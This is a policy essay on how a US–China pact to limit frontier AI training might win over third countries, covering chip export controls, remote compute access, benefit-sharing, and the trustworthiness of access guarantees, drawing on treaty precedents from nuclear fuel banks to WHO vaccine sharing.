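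Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the BIS rule, which requires a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other places. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or about 758 H100s at 15,824 units each. Data centres that share work as a single system count together. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips have arrived. It adds licence requirements for supplying advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that the chips would end up elsewhere.

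Moonshot's recent dealings show why location matters so little. Kratsios said in July that the company had used advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. In early November it was reportedly seeking remote access to chips in Europe, and American law did not then restrict such access (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). It had also arranged a $150 million deal for chips in an Indonesian data centre, but dropped it after the rule came out (The Information, *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*).

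If the two powers gave chips to a country like Indonesia, they would therefore need terms covering its customers as well as its own projects. The American threshold would be far too high for a pact like MIRI's. By the arithmetic above, 758 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 31 days. MIRI's draft starts monitoring at a level 47 times lower.

Remote access also helps the bargain, because it lets the powers share computing without shipping chips. A researcher in Jakarta can use a monitored data centre abroad almost as easily as Moonshot could have used one in Indonesia.

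### Could chips be rationed like plutonium?

Nuclear suppliers could restrict the spread of the bomb because every bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue that AI has no comparable ingredient. Chips are the closest equivalent, but smugglers have reportedly brought large numbers of Nvidia's best chips into China. The few companies that dominate the supply chain may lose their position as others copy them, and export controls give buyers a reason to develop substitutes. Better algorithms reduce the need for chips, and people can copy models and knowledge without limit.

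Horowitz and Kahn also argue that it is easier to draw a clear line for nuclear weapons than for AI. Even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees and most of its uses are commercial. They would prefer to govern AI through standards, as countries do with civil aviation and telecommunications.

People who favour controlling chips reply that advanced chips are extremely hard to make. Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC uses ASML's machines to make around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors that go into them, and two or three companies dominate the special memory the chips need. Scher and colleagues' plan for tracking new chips relies on this concentration, but they acknowledge that China has its own emerging supply chain.

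The recent restrictions offer some evidence for this reply. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). No such delay has been observed yet, but the company's forecast suggests that a capable developer cannot easily replace the chips with cleverer methods.

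Other evidence suggests that banned chips get past the controls. Bloomberg obtained documents that appear to show Moonshot renting 32 servers with banned Nvidia B300 chips inside China (Stan 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Moonshot disputes the documents. If each server held eight chips, as is common, the 256 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about three months, even if they were no faster than H100s.

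A leak of that size would hardly affect the race between the United States and China, whose laboratories use many thousands of chips, but it could be enough to break MIRI's cap. Chip controls can slow a rival even if some chips get through, but a pact with a low cap would have to stop third countries from secretly gathering even a few hundred. A higher cap would be easier to enforce but would permit more capable models.

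A pact between the two powers would address part of Horowitz and Kahn's case. Their examples of smuggling and substitution both concern China, which under the pact would help enforce the restrictions. A third country that wanted forbidden chips would have far fewer places to get them. The powers would also need to ration only the computing power for large training runs, not AI in general. Horowitz and Kahn observe that if freely available models are good enough for most purposes, states will have less reason to accumulate chips. They present this as a difficulty for controlling AI, but it would also make a limit on frontier training easier to accept.

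The pact would not stop a forbidden model from being copied once it had been trained. A stolen quantity of plutonium can make only so many bombs, whereas a single successful training run on smuggled chips produces a file that anyone who obtains it can copy. Inspectors who later found the chips could not recover the model. Rationing chips could therefore delay a forbidden model, perhaps by years, but a single failure could allow it to spread.

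## What do third countries want, and what can they get without a treaty?

In late 2026, a government can get a lot of AI without promising to limit its own AI development. American and Chinese suppliers compete for its business, and anyone can download capable models for free. A benefit-sharing bargain would have to offer something governments want and cannot already get.

### What governments have asked for

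Governments' recent statements and spending plans show four aims: cheap use of AI, the ability to build it at home, income from it, and a say in the rules. Most governments have more than one of these aims but prioritize them differently.

The Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, made the broadest statement. It spoke in July 2026 at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Group of 77 (2026) called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". Its members wanted computing capacity, finance, technology transfer and "policy space", the freedom to choose their own policies. They expected the next divide between countries to depend less on access to AI than on the capacity to develop, govern and adapt it. Before the meeting, the group had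 also asked for technology "on concessional and preferential terms", which is close to what developing countries sought and failed to get in the ozone negotiations.

The group accepted that transparency, human oversight and safeguards matter, but wanted "concrete support" so that every country could implement them. This is the closest its statement comes to a bargain, since it pairs obligations with help, as the Montreal Protocol did. But a cap on training is much more demanding than transparency, and it would reduce the policy space that the group also wants.

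Before the Dialogue, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online reports that governments were the only kind of contributor to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. Contributors chose whether to write, so this was not a proper survey of officials, and a government that ranks safety second may still care about it a great deal. Even so, the submissions give little reason to think that most governments fear AI as much as Finke assumes the signatories of his agreement would. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the meeting's co-chairs found four areas of emerging agreement. One included the view that countries need "capacity, not access alone", and none was a limit on frontier AI.

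Several of the countries that would matter most to a pact are paying to build AI at home. India approved its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion, partly to subsidise computing power and train Indian models. France announced €109 billion of planned investment, most of it private, at the AI summit it hosted in February 2025. Companies in the United Arab Emirates train their own models, and in May 2025 the country announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, planned with the United States, that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power.

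All three governments also want influence. The National Informatics Centre's *India Highlights Inclusive Approach to AI Governance at UN Headquarters* reports that at the UN in September 2025, the senior official of India's IT ministry called for meaningful participation by the Global South. The declaration from the summit India hosted in February 2026 states that AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity" (Indian Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). French and Emirati officials co-chaired an earlier AI governance dialogue in Geneva, whose conclusions appear in the ITU's *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (2025). The UAE is far richer than most of the Group of 77, but its UN mission aligned itself with the group's position and named expanding AI's opportunities as a priority.

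Brazil has a national AI plan worth about R$23 billion (roughly $4 billion), which includes a large supercomputer. At the Delhi summit, it was among the countries whose speeches turned the discussion towards risks such as "digital domination", according to Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary*. In July 2026 it became one of the 29 founding signatories of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Ten African states also signed. African governments have asked for money more explicitly than most. In Kigali in April 2025, many of them and the African Union endorsed a declaration that proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund.

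Governments are less direct about wanting income from AI. The Group of 77 calls data a strategic resource and wants developing countries to have a larger role in the data economy. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) warns that developing countries could come to depend on foreign systems trained on their own national data. On this view, poorer countries supply the data and then pay for the systems built with it. Countries that host data centres can earn rent, but UN Secretary-General António Guterres complained that nearby communities often bear the burden without the benefits (the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*).

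The South Centre, an intergovernmental organization of developing countries, also insists that AI governance "cannot be decided by a handful of large economies alone". A pact between two economies would have that defect from the start, even if its benefits were generous.

### What the United States offers its partners

American policy since 2025 has been to sell AI abroad before China does. In July 2025, *The Other AI Race* (Lu and Winter-Levy, 2025) urged Washington to put American AI at the centre of its dealings with the Global South. Two days later, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies can propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications, and the government can support the ones it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. One stated aim of the order is to make other countries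 less dependent on technology from America's adversaries.

A country that buys such a package has to follow American export rules, which mostly concern who else might get the chips, but it does not have to stop training advanced models. The package could even speed up a near-frontier country's own programme.

In July 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that the United States had relaxed its curbs on AI chips for the Emirates after they supported it in the conflict with Iran. The case shows that Washington asks for support from its allies, and the Emirates gained access by providing it. If the two powers later asked them to accept limits in return for chips, the Emirates could reasonably reply that they had already earned the chips through that support.

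Washington also offers a place in its alliances. In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks from China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. As reported, the accord does not ask the partners to restrain their own AI development. It would also complicate a joint offer, because Washington would have to invite China into the new scheme when its partners had just organised against that country.

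Some buyers can set their own terms. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) point out in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that India was already OpenAI's second-largest market. They suggest that India could demand access to frontier AI and to what its developers need to build such systems themselves. That would be close to the opposite of a benefit-sharing bargain, since India would get help reaching the frontier in return for its business.

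### Chinese models and a new organization in Shanghai

China's most valuable offer is probably its open-weight models. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and some months behind the strongest American models, but the gap makes little difference to most hospitals or schools. According to NPR's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026), they appeal especially to developing countries and often cost less to use than American models, most of which are closed. Hosted models are becoming cheaper too. In November 2026 EconoTimes reported that Alibaba's leading model, Qwen4-Max, cost 25 per cent less in Singapore than Qwen3.8-Max.

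A government still needs hardware to run a free model. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they take up 2,800 gigabytes, and an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. A government would need 35 H100s just to load the model, which would cost about $1 million at 2025 prices. Compressing the parameters to half a byte each would reduce that to 18 chips, still more than the 16 that MIRI's draft agreement would leave unmonitored. A country can rent the hardware or choose a smaller model, but a pact that controlled chips would have some influence even over models that anyone can download.

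China has also begun to build institutions. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) describes how its diplomacy has shifted from infrastructure and technical standards towards the norms and institutions of AI governance. WAICO is the main result. By August 2026 it had 37 members, including 13 African states, Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Many members used AI or hosted data centres, but few were among the countries most likely to be near the frontier. India, France, Canada and the Emirates had not joined.

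According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, the founding agreement's purposes include making AI more accessible and addressing its risks together. Its functions include matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, training people, aligning technical standards and encouraging open-source development. Any state can apply, and the agreement sets no membership criteria. Magliveras describes no duty to limit frontier development, so a government can join and still train any model it likes.

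WAICO's voting rules may appeal to countries that want a say. Its council seeks consensus but can otherwise decide by two-thirds of the members present and voting, provided at least two-thirds of all members are present. If all 38 founding members took part, 26 would make a quorum, and 18 votes could carry a decision. No member would have a veto, whereas MIRI's draft gives one to the United States and China. Formal equality may still give many WAICO members little influence in practice. SESEC notes that most have limited technical capabilities and considers it an open question whether they will simply adopt China-led standards.

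WAICO is still untested because its founding agreement takes effect only after three ratifications. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), making China the first of the 38 founding members to do so (EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026)).

President Xi's accompanying pledges were modest. Over five years, China will offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars and help 30 countries use an AI system for weather warnings. It will also work with six regional and international groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, to develop centres for applying AI, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). The training averages fewer than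 eight places a year for each of some 130 developing countries. The pledges include no set amount of money or computing power, and they do not require recipients to limit their own AI.

Patrick Cronin, of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, calls the initiative a potential "tech trap" that could tie countries to Chinese technology. Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, also sees an opportunity for Beijing to make other countries dependent, particularly while America offers no cheap open alternatives. But she thinks developing countries may find the offer attractive because American frontier models are expensive and Western-led institutions gave them little say in writing the rules (in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*). Buying a complete American package would create a similar dependence. A government worried about either supplier can buy from both, which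 is one of the main advantages of the present competition.

The supply of new Chinese open models may not last. According to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions on advanced models in July 2026, although Chinese laboratories said they had felt no government pressure to close theirs. Schaefer says companies might stop releasing open models anyway, because larger models cost more to train, so companies need to earn more from them, and because more capable models are riskier to release. Third countries' alternative to a treaty could therefore shrink even without an agreement between the two powers.

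### Would markets spread AI anyway?

Benefit sharing may be redundant if companies already sell AI everywhere and give some of it away. Dennis and colleagues raised this objection in early 2025, and it has grown stronger since. Guterres told the Geneva meeting that the internet took 15 years to reach a billion people and AI took two.

The objection is more serious for a bargain than for aid. An aid programme that gives people something they would have bought anyway wastes money, but a bargain that does so fails altogether, because the recipient has no reason to accept limits in return.

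Markets, however, do not reach everyone equally. About 2.2 billion people are still offline, according to the head of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Wiaterek and Snoeij argue that companies invest less in poorer countries because they expect low profits and regulatory trouble. Like Ho and colleagues, they also see weak infrastructure and education as obstacles. A clinic without reliable electricity cannot use even a free model. Guterres called public investment in developing countries' AI capacity "a rounding error" compared with private investment in AI infrastructure, which approached half a trillion dollars in a year.

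The market also serves the four aims unequally.

| Aim | Available without a treaty | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap use | Downloadable models and inexpensive hosted services | Power, internet connections and skills in poorer countries; secure access to the newest models |
| Domestic capability | Open models to adapt, some training, and chips for countries that suppliers trust | Enough computing power for most countries to train advanced models |
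| Income | Rent from data centres and sales of local applications | A share of the leading AI companies' profits |
| A say in the rules | A seat at the UN Dialogue and, for members, a vote in WAICO | Influence over what the United States and China build |

The redundancy objection is therefore strong for ordinary chatbots and weak for most other benefits. A bargain aimed at user countries would do better to offer electricity, training, money or votes than subscriptions to a model. Some of these may also become available without conditions. UN agencies already run 623 projects to build AI capacity, though only 87 involve more than one agency, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Guterres plans to recommend a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing. If donors financed it well, poorer countries would need the two powers'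 offer less.

Near-frontier countries most want domestic capability, which the limits would restrict. How much they would lose depends on how high the cap is. India could train a useful model for Indian languages with far less computing power than a frontier model needs, so a high cap would hardly affect that part of its plans. Under MIRI's low thresholds, the same project could need American and Chinese approval. A higher cap would therefore reduce the benefits needed to win these countries over, but it would also provide less protection.

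### If the two powers stopped competing

None of the American or Chinese offers described here requires a country to limit frontier development. Each power wants customers and allies, and such a condition would send some of them to its rival. While this competition continues, a third country can get access from either side or both and keep its own programme.

A joint restriction on supply would change what countries can get without a treaty, and so the smallest promised benefit they would accept. The table shows this minimum for each of the invented countries from the participation condition, with the same 70 per cent chance that the givers keep their promise. Only the outside option varies.

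| Behaviour of the two powers | User country: outside option | User country: smallest acceptable offer | Near-frontier country: outside option | Near-frontier country: smallest acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compete harder | 2.5 | 3.9 | 3 | 7.1 |
| As in the original example | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2 | 5.7 |
| Restrict supply together | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 | 4.3 |

If the powers restricted supply together, they could win over the user country with about a quarter of the access they would have to offer if they competed harder. If the country accepted the smallest such offer, it would end up with 0.5, compared with 2.5 under competition.

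Economists use the word "cartel" for sellers who agree to hold back supply to get better terms. These sellers would want restraint instead of money, and they could sincerely say that they were preventing a catastrophe. Many governments would still notice that the two richest suppliers had stopped competing, kept their own lead and begun to attach conditions to something that used to be cheap. Speakers at the Delhi summit had already warned that AI could concentrate power and wealth in a few countries, according to Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary* (2026). Theorists who expect superpowers to collude would see their prediction come true.

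The cartel also could not fully control access to AI. The powers could stop new open-weight releases, but nobody could recall models that people had already downloaded. Freezing the frontier would even help those models keep their value, because if the best open model was eight months behind when the pact began, it would fall no further behind. The powers would have more control over chips and over hosted services, which can become unavailable quickly, as two of Anthropic's models did for a time in June 2026.

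French or Emirati companies could take over part of the market if their governments stayed outside the pact. This is another reason to bring in near-frontier countries early. Each of the two powers might also try to gain customers and goodwill by quietly selling a little more than the agreement allowed, and each would suspect the other of doing so.

The powers would look less like a cartel if they jointly controlled only what a country needs to build a forbidden model, chiefly large training clusters and the weights of unreleased frontier models, and let companies keep competing to sell everything else. User countries would then have little reason to join, but their restraint matters least. Near-frontier countries would find it harder to build such a model on their own, but their hospitals and businesses could still buy AI from the cheapest supplier.

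Under a restriction of this kind, the powers could not use ordinary access as an inducement, because outsiders would have it too. They might instead guarantee supply. A government that runs its public services on Chinese open models has no assurance that Beijing will allow another release, and one that relies on American chips has to stay on good terms with Washington. A binding promise to maintain access through changes of policy or government could be worth more to such a country than another discount, if it believed the promise.

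## Why would a third country trust a promise of access?

Under a benefit-sharing bargain, a country would accept limits at the start and receive most of the access later. By then it might have little power to object if the access stopped.

### Why the promise weakens as the country complies

Suppose a near-frontier country closes its AI programme. For the first year or so it could quickly reopen the programme, so the two powers have good reason to keep it satisfied. Several years later, its researchers have changed jobs or moved abroad and its chips are out of date, so the powers have less to fear from breaking their word. Economists call this a time-inconsistency problem, because a government can sincerely make a promise today that it will not want to keep later.

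In an invented example, the powers give up 1.5 units of value a year to provide access and gain 2 units a year from the country's restraint. They value each year's gains and losses at 95 per cent of the previous year's. If they stop providing access, they save 1.5 units every year, a total worth 30 units today, but they lose 2 units a year once the country catches up.

| Years the country would need to catch up | Loss to the powers, in today's terms | Do they keep their promise? |
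|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | Yes |
| 5 | 31 | Yes, barely |
| 8 | 27 | No |

In the game-theoretic model of a leader and a laggard, the laggard can always return to the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. A country that has dismantled its laboratories has lost most of that protection. The powers would stop providing access once the country needed more than about 5.6 years to return to the race.

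The example leaves out the powers' reputation. If they cheated one country, others might leave the treaty. But governments often break promises to poorer countries without much penalty. Dennis and colleagues point out that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid, 0.7 per cent of national income, in 2023. They expect this record to make recipients sceptical of promises about AI, which no court can enforce as it would a domestic law.

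### When access becomes a threat

The supplier could also use the access to coerce the country. Dennis and colleagues describe a scenario in which the arrangement starts out fair, but once the country runs its economy and public services on foreign AI, the supplier threatens to withdraw it unless the country adopts some policy.

*The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) describes a small case of this kind. The United States sanctioned Karim Khan, prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, over the court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. Khan then reportedly lost access to an email account hosted by Microsoft. According to press reports, Microsoft had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose the service entirely.

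Dependence on access can change whether a country should join. The invented user country in the participation condition expected access worth 3, with a 70 per cent chance of delivery. Joining was worth 1.9 to it and refusing 1.5. Now suppose that losing the access would leave it 2 units worse off than if it had never had any, perhaps because its hospitals had stopped training people to do the work. The 30 per cent chance of that loss reduces the value of joining to 1.3, so the country refuses.

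That calculation makes the bargain look a little worse than it is, because a country that refuses will probably buy foreign AI anyway and come to depend on it. But that country could spread its purchases among competing suppliers, and it would still have its own programme.

### Who got Mythos in April

Two American decisions in 2026 suggest how reliable access is now. On 7 April, Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws, and offered it only to selected organisations through a scheme called Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *Europe’s finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks* reports that no European bank was among the launch partners, and that the White House blocked a plan to add roughly 70 organisations. The White House was concerned about misuse and thought the facilities and monitoring for a wider release did not yet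 exist.

Foreign institutions wanted the model so they could find their own weaknesses before attackers with similar tools did. Germany's central bank urged the EU to demand access. The European Commission sent officials to San Francisco, according to TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model*. Indian payment companies also asked to test it (Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026)). But Switzerland's financial regulator warned that immediate, broad access could overwhelm banks' ability to respond to what the model found.

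*US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate Mythos at first. Institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, eventually got access, according to Fortune (2026). So even friendly governments had to ask for the newest model case by case.

### Nineteen days in June

The June decision took away access that customers already had. On 12 June, the US government issued an export-control order requiring Anthropic to suspend all use of two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by foreign nationals anywhere, including its own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Its other models kept working. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way to bypass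 Fable's safeguards, but it considered the flaw narrow and called the order a misunderstanding.

Two weeks later the Commerce Department exempted "certain trusted partners" from the restriction on Mythos 5. Anthropic could then supply the model only to American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to take further steps against misuse. The company began restoring access at home and abroad the next day (Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026)).

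A careful foreign customer could hardly have foreseen the order. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had concluded in three published opinions that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and companies had relied on those opinions for years. The order treated such use as an export. One customer, a legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn it.

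Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that a foreign government had switched off the most advanced model while hospitals in Britain were piloting it and researchers were studying it (Rennolds (2026), *'Wake-up call'*). Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that others could cut off a country that did not control its own AI. The European Commission objected that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Euronews (2026)). President Macron urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself and warned that American companies could lose value if they switched off access (Newsday (2026)).

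Many politicians wanted their countries to build more of their own AI. Proposals in India included a fund of ₹500 billion (about $5 billion) a year and the use of open-source and Chinese models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. A German member of the European Parliament proposed pooling computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain (Nolan 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*).

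Others tried to secure their access to American AI. G7 leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced models, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The EU's most senior digital official travelled to Washington to sign a declaration on AI supply chains, and his main request was guaranteed access. Reiners (2026) reports in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* that he came home without even an informal guarantee.

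Reiners nonetheless thinks Europeans exaggerate the danger. In his view, the order was a hasty reaction to a reported flaw, using the only tool available. A government that wanted to coerce its allies, he says, could do it without damaging its own most profitable companies. He is probably right about the motive, but a hospital loses its service either way, and the order affected countries that had done nothing wrong.

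Neither decision broke a treaty, because Washington had promised these users nothing. They show how a supplier behaves without a formal commitment, which might have made it more careful. Washington's refusal to give the EU any guarantee is more worrying, because the bargain would consist largely of guarantees. If the near-frontier country and the user country in the earlier example each lowered their estimate of the chance of delivery from 70 to 50 per cent, the powers would have to offer the first access worth 8 instead of 5.7, and the second 3.4 instead of 2.4.

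### Seabed mining and the weapons conventions

Earlier treaties also promised technology that members could not be sure of getting. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treated deep-sea minerals as the common heritage of mankind and provided for the Enterprise, an organisation that would mine them on behalf of all members. If the Enterprise could not buy equivalent technology on the open market, companies that wanted to mine the seabed would have to sell it theirs on fair commercial terms. Developing countries had a similar claim to the companies' technology.

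The United States refused to sign, and most other industrial countries did not ratify. In 1994, a few months before the convention took effect, governments adopted a second agreement that set the duty aside. The Enterprise and developing countries would have to look for technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If that failed, companies and their governments might be asked to cooperate.

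Developing countries accepted the seabed rules in the Law of the Sea Convention as part of a package that also contained navigation rights the naval powers wanted. The United States did not join, but in 1983 President Reagan announced that it would respect the convention's balance of interests on navigation. It therefore got much of what it had wanted from the package without sharing any mining technology. The two AI powers could similarly get what they want without providing access if third countries closed their programmes before the articles on access took effect.

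Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, makes a promise much like the one in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It commits members to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of biology, but sets no amounts. Members waited until 2022 to ask a working group to develop a mechanism for carrying it out.

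The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 did somewhat better. Its permanent organisation trains chemists and supports laboratories, and the convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members, so membership has commercial value. But many supplier countries also belong to the Australia Group, an informal body that coordinates export controls on chemical and biological goods. In 1992, as negotiations on the convention were ending, the group said it would review its controls with the aim of removing them for convention members that complied fully. It still maintains common controls. Its members can argue that some signatories might cheat, but countries that joined the convention hoping for unrestricted trade did not get it.

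### Virus samples for vaccines

The World Health Organization (WHO) has a more precise arrangement for influenza. Vaccine makers need samples of new flu viruses, which countries send to a network of laboratories that WHO coordinates. Around the end of 2006, Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples after it learned that a foreign company had used an Indonesian virus to develop a vaccine. Indonesia expected richer countries to buy most of the doses.

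Under a framework that WHO members adopted in 2011, manufacturers that receive such samples sign contracts with WHO. A vaccine maker chooses from a list of commitments, such as donating at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine as it is produced, or reserving that share for sale at an affordable price. Companies that use the network also pay about $28 million a year, half its running costs.

These contracts avoid much of the timing problem. A company has to sign to get the virus, and flu keeps changing, so countries always have new samples they could withhold. But no influenza pandemic has yet tested whether the vaccines would arrive. A government could also stop a company from exporting them, as India did with Covid-19 vaccines in 2021, delaying deliveries to many poorer countries.

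WHO members tried to extend the idea to other diseases in the Pandemic Agreement, adopted in May 2025. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of their production, at least half of it as a donation. But members left the details to an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits, and missed their May 2026 deadline for finishing it. Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished (WHO 2026).

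September talks on the WHO Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) ended without consensus, although delegates saw views converging (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador, who co-chairs them, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Members now aim to finish in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

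The delay protects countries from giving up samples under the new agreement before they know what they will receive. Third countries could likewise refuse to sign an AI treaty until it specified their access. But they could keep developing advanced AI during the negotiations, so the two powers would have more to lose from two years of delay.

### Paying in advance

A country has least to fear if it receives the benefit before it gives anything up. The two great powers could pay it a large sum at signing, or build it power stations and internet connections, which neither could switch off from abroad. But the country might then take the benefit and keep its programme, as the laggard does in Stafford and Trager's model.

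A trust fund would protect both sides better. The powers would deposit the money at the start, and an independent trustee would pay the country each year that inspectors confirmed it was complying. A fund earning 4 per cent after inflation would need $2.5 billion to pay $100 million a year indefinitely.

The powers would give up the freedom to stop payments over an unrelated dispute, and they would have to agree not to act against the trustee. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed cutting a Swiss bank, MBaer, off from the American financial system. Chavez reports that the bank, which was already appealing a Swiss order to revoke its licence, dropped the appeal the next day and went into liquidation. A fund would therefore need exemptions from both powers' sanctions, and probably deposits in more than one currency.

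### Contracts with AI companies

An AI treaty could use an arrangement similar to the flu framework's. In return for permission to sell in member countries, a company could sign a contract with the treaty's agency reserving, say, 5 per cent of its computing capacity for countries that had accepted limits. The agency could take the company to arbitration if it sold that capacity to someone else.

A contract protects a country from the company that supplies it, but the company's government can still cut off access. Chavez points out that American sanctions override any contract. Microsoft has promised to challenge orders to suspend its European operations, and it keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use if it had to stop. Chavez thinks that such measures can slow a cutoff but that only the US government can limit its own power to order one.

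Chavez would let the US government cut off a trusted partner only for specific reasons, such as evading sanctions or stealing a model's parameters. The partner would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, and essential public services would keep running even in an emergency. Chavez calls the present arrangement "permanent power, temporary restraint". A president can cancel an executive order overnight, so Congress should eventually put the cutoff rules into law.

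Such a law would have made the June order harder to issue by requiring the government to choose the narrowest restriction that addressed the danger. But officials might still have declared an emergency. Chavez also writes only about the United States. China would need a comparable law, and foreigners might doubt that a Chinese court would enforce it against the government.

Washington can also bind itself by giving up the means to break its promise. It used to deliberately degrade its civilian GPS signal. It stopped in 2000, and in 2007 committed to building future satellites without that capability. The two powers could similarly supply AI chips that nobody could disable from abroad. That would reassure the recipient, but it would remove a safeguard that MIRI's draft agreement would allow.

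### A fuel bank for AI

A reserve gives a country time to find another supplier. The IAEA owns about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan, enough to fill one large power reactor. The reserve began operating in 2019, after donors pledged about $150 million, including $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American organisation. A country can buy from the reserve if a disruption stops its normal supply, it cannot get fuel commercially, and it is obeying its safeguards agreement. It does not have to give up its right to enrich uranium.

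No country used the uranium bank in its first five years. That does not make it a failure, since its purpose is to make countries less afraid of relying on imports. But it is hard to show that it has persuaded any country not to build an enrichment plant. The bank's uranium also has to be made into fuel rods at a factory before a reactor can use it.

An AI reserve would consist of a copy of an advanced model and enough chips to run it, held in a country that both powers trusted. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s would cost about $300 million, twice the pledges for the fuel bank. The model would normally become outdated within months, but it could stay useful for years under a pact that halted the development of more advanced models. Unlike uranium, the model could be used repeatedly without running out.

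The powers would have to accept that someone else could switch the model on. One method is to encrypt the model and divide the key among the United States, China, the host, the treaty's agency and a representative of the recipients, so that any three of them could unlock it. The two powers could not block its use even if they acted together. They would also have to accept the security risks of keeping chips and an unreleased model abroad.

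### Two suppliers

A country could ask both the United States and China for access, so that if one stopped supplying it, the other still would. If each power has a 30 per cent chance of breaking its promise, and the two chances are independent, there is only a 9 per cent chance that both will break their promises. The near-frontier country would then accept a minimum of about 4.4 in access, instead of 5.7. But if the same events would make both powers stop, the second supplier adds nothing.

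A pact would make the two powers less independent of each other, because they would be cooperating to enforce the same limits. Even without one, both governments increasingly want a say in who may use the most advanced models, as Li reported in *AI's new gatekeepers* (July 2026).

A treaty could require each power to replace the other's service if the other cut it off, unless inspectors had found a violation, in which case both would stop. Washington would then have to tolerate China supplying a country that the United States was trying to pressure, and Beijing would have to accept the same in return. Recipients would need systems that could run on either country's models, which costs money and takes practice.

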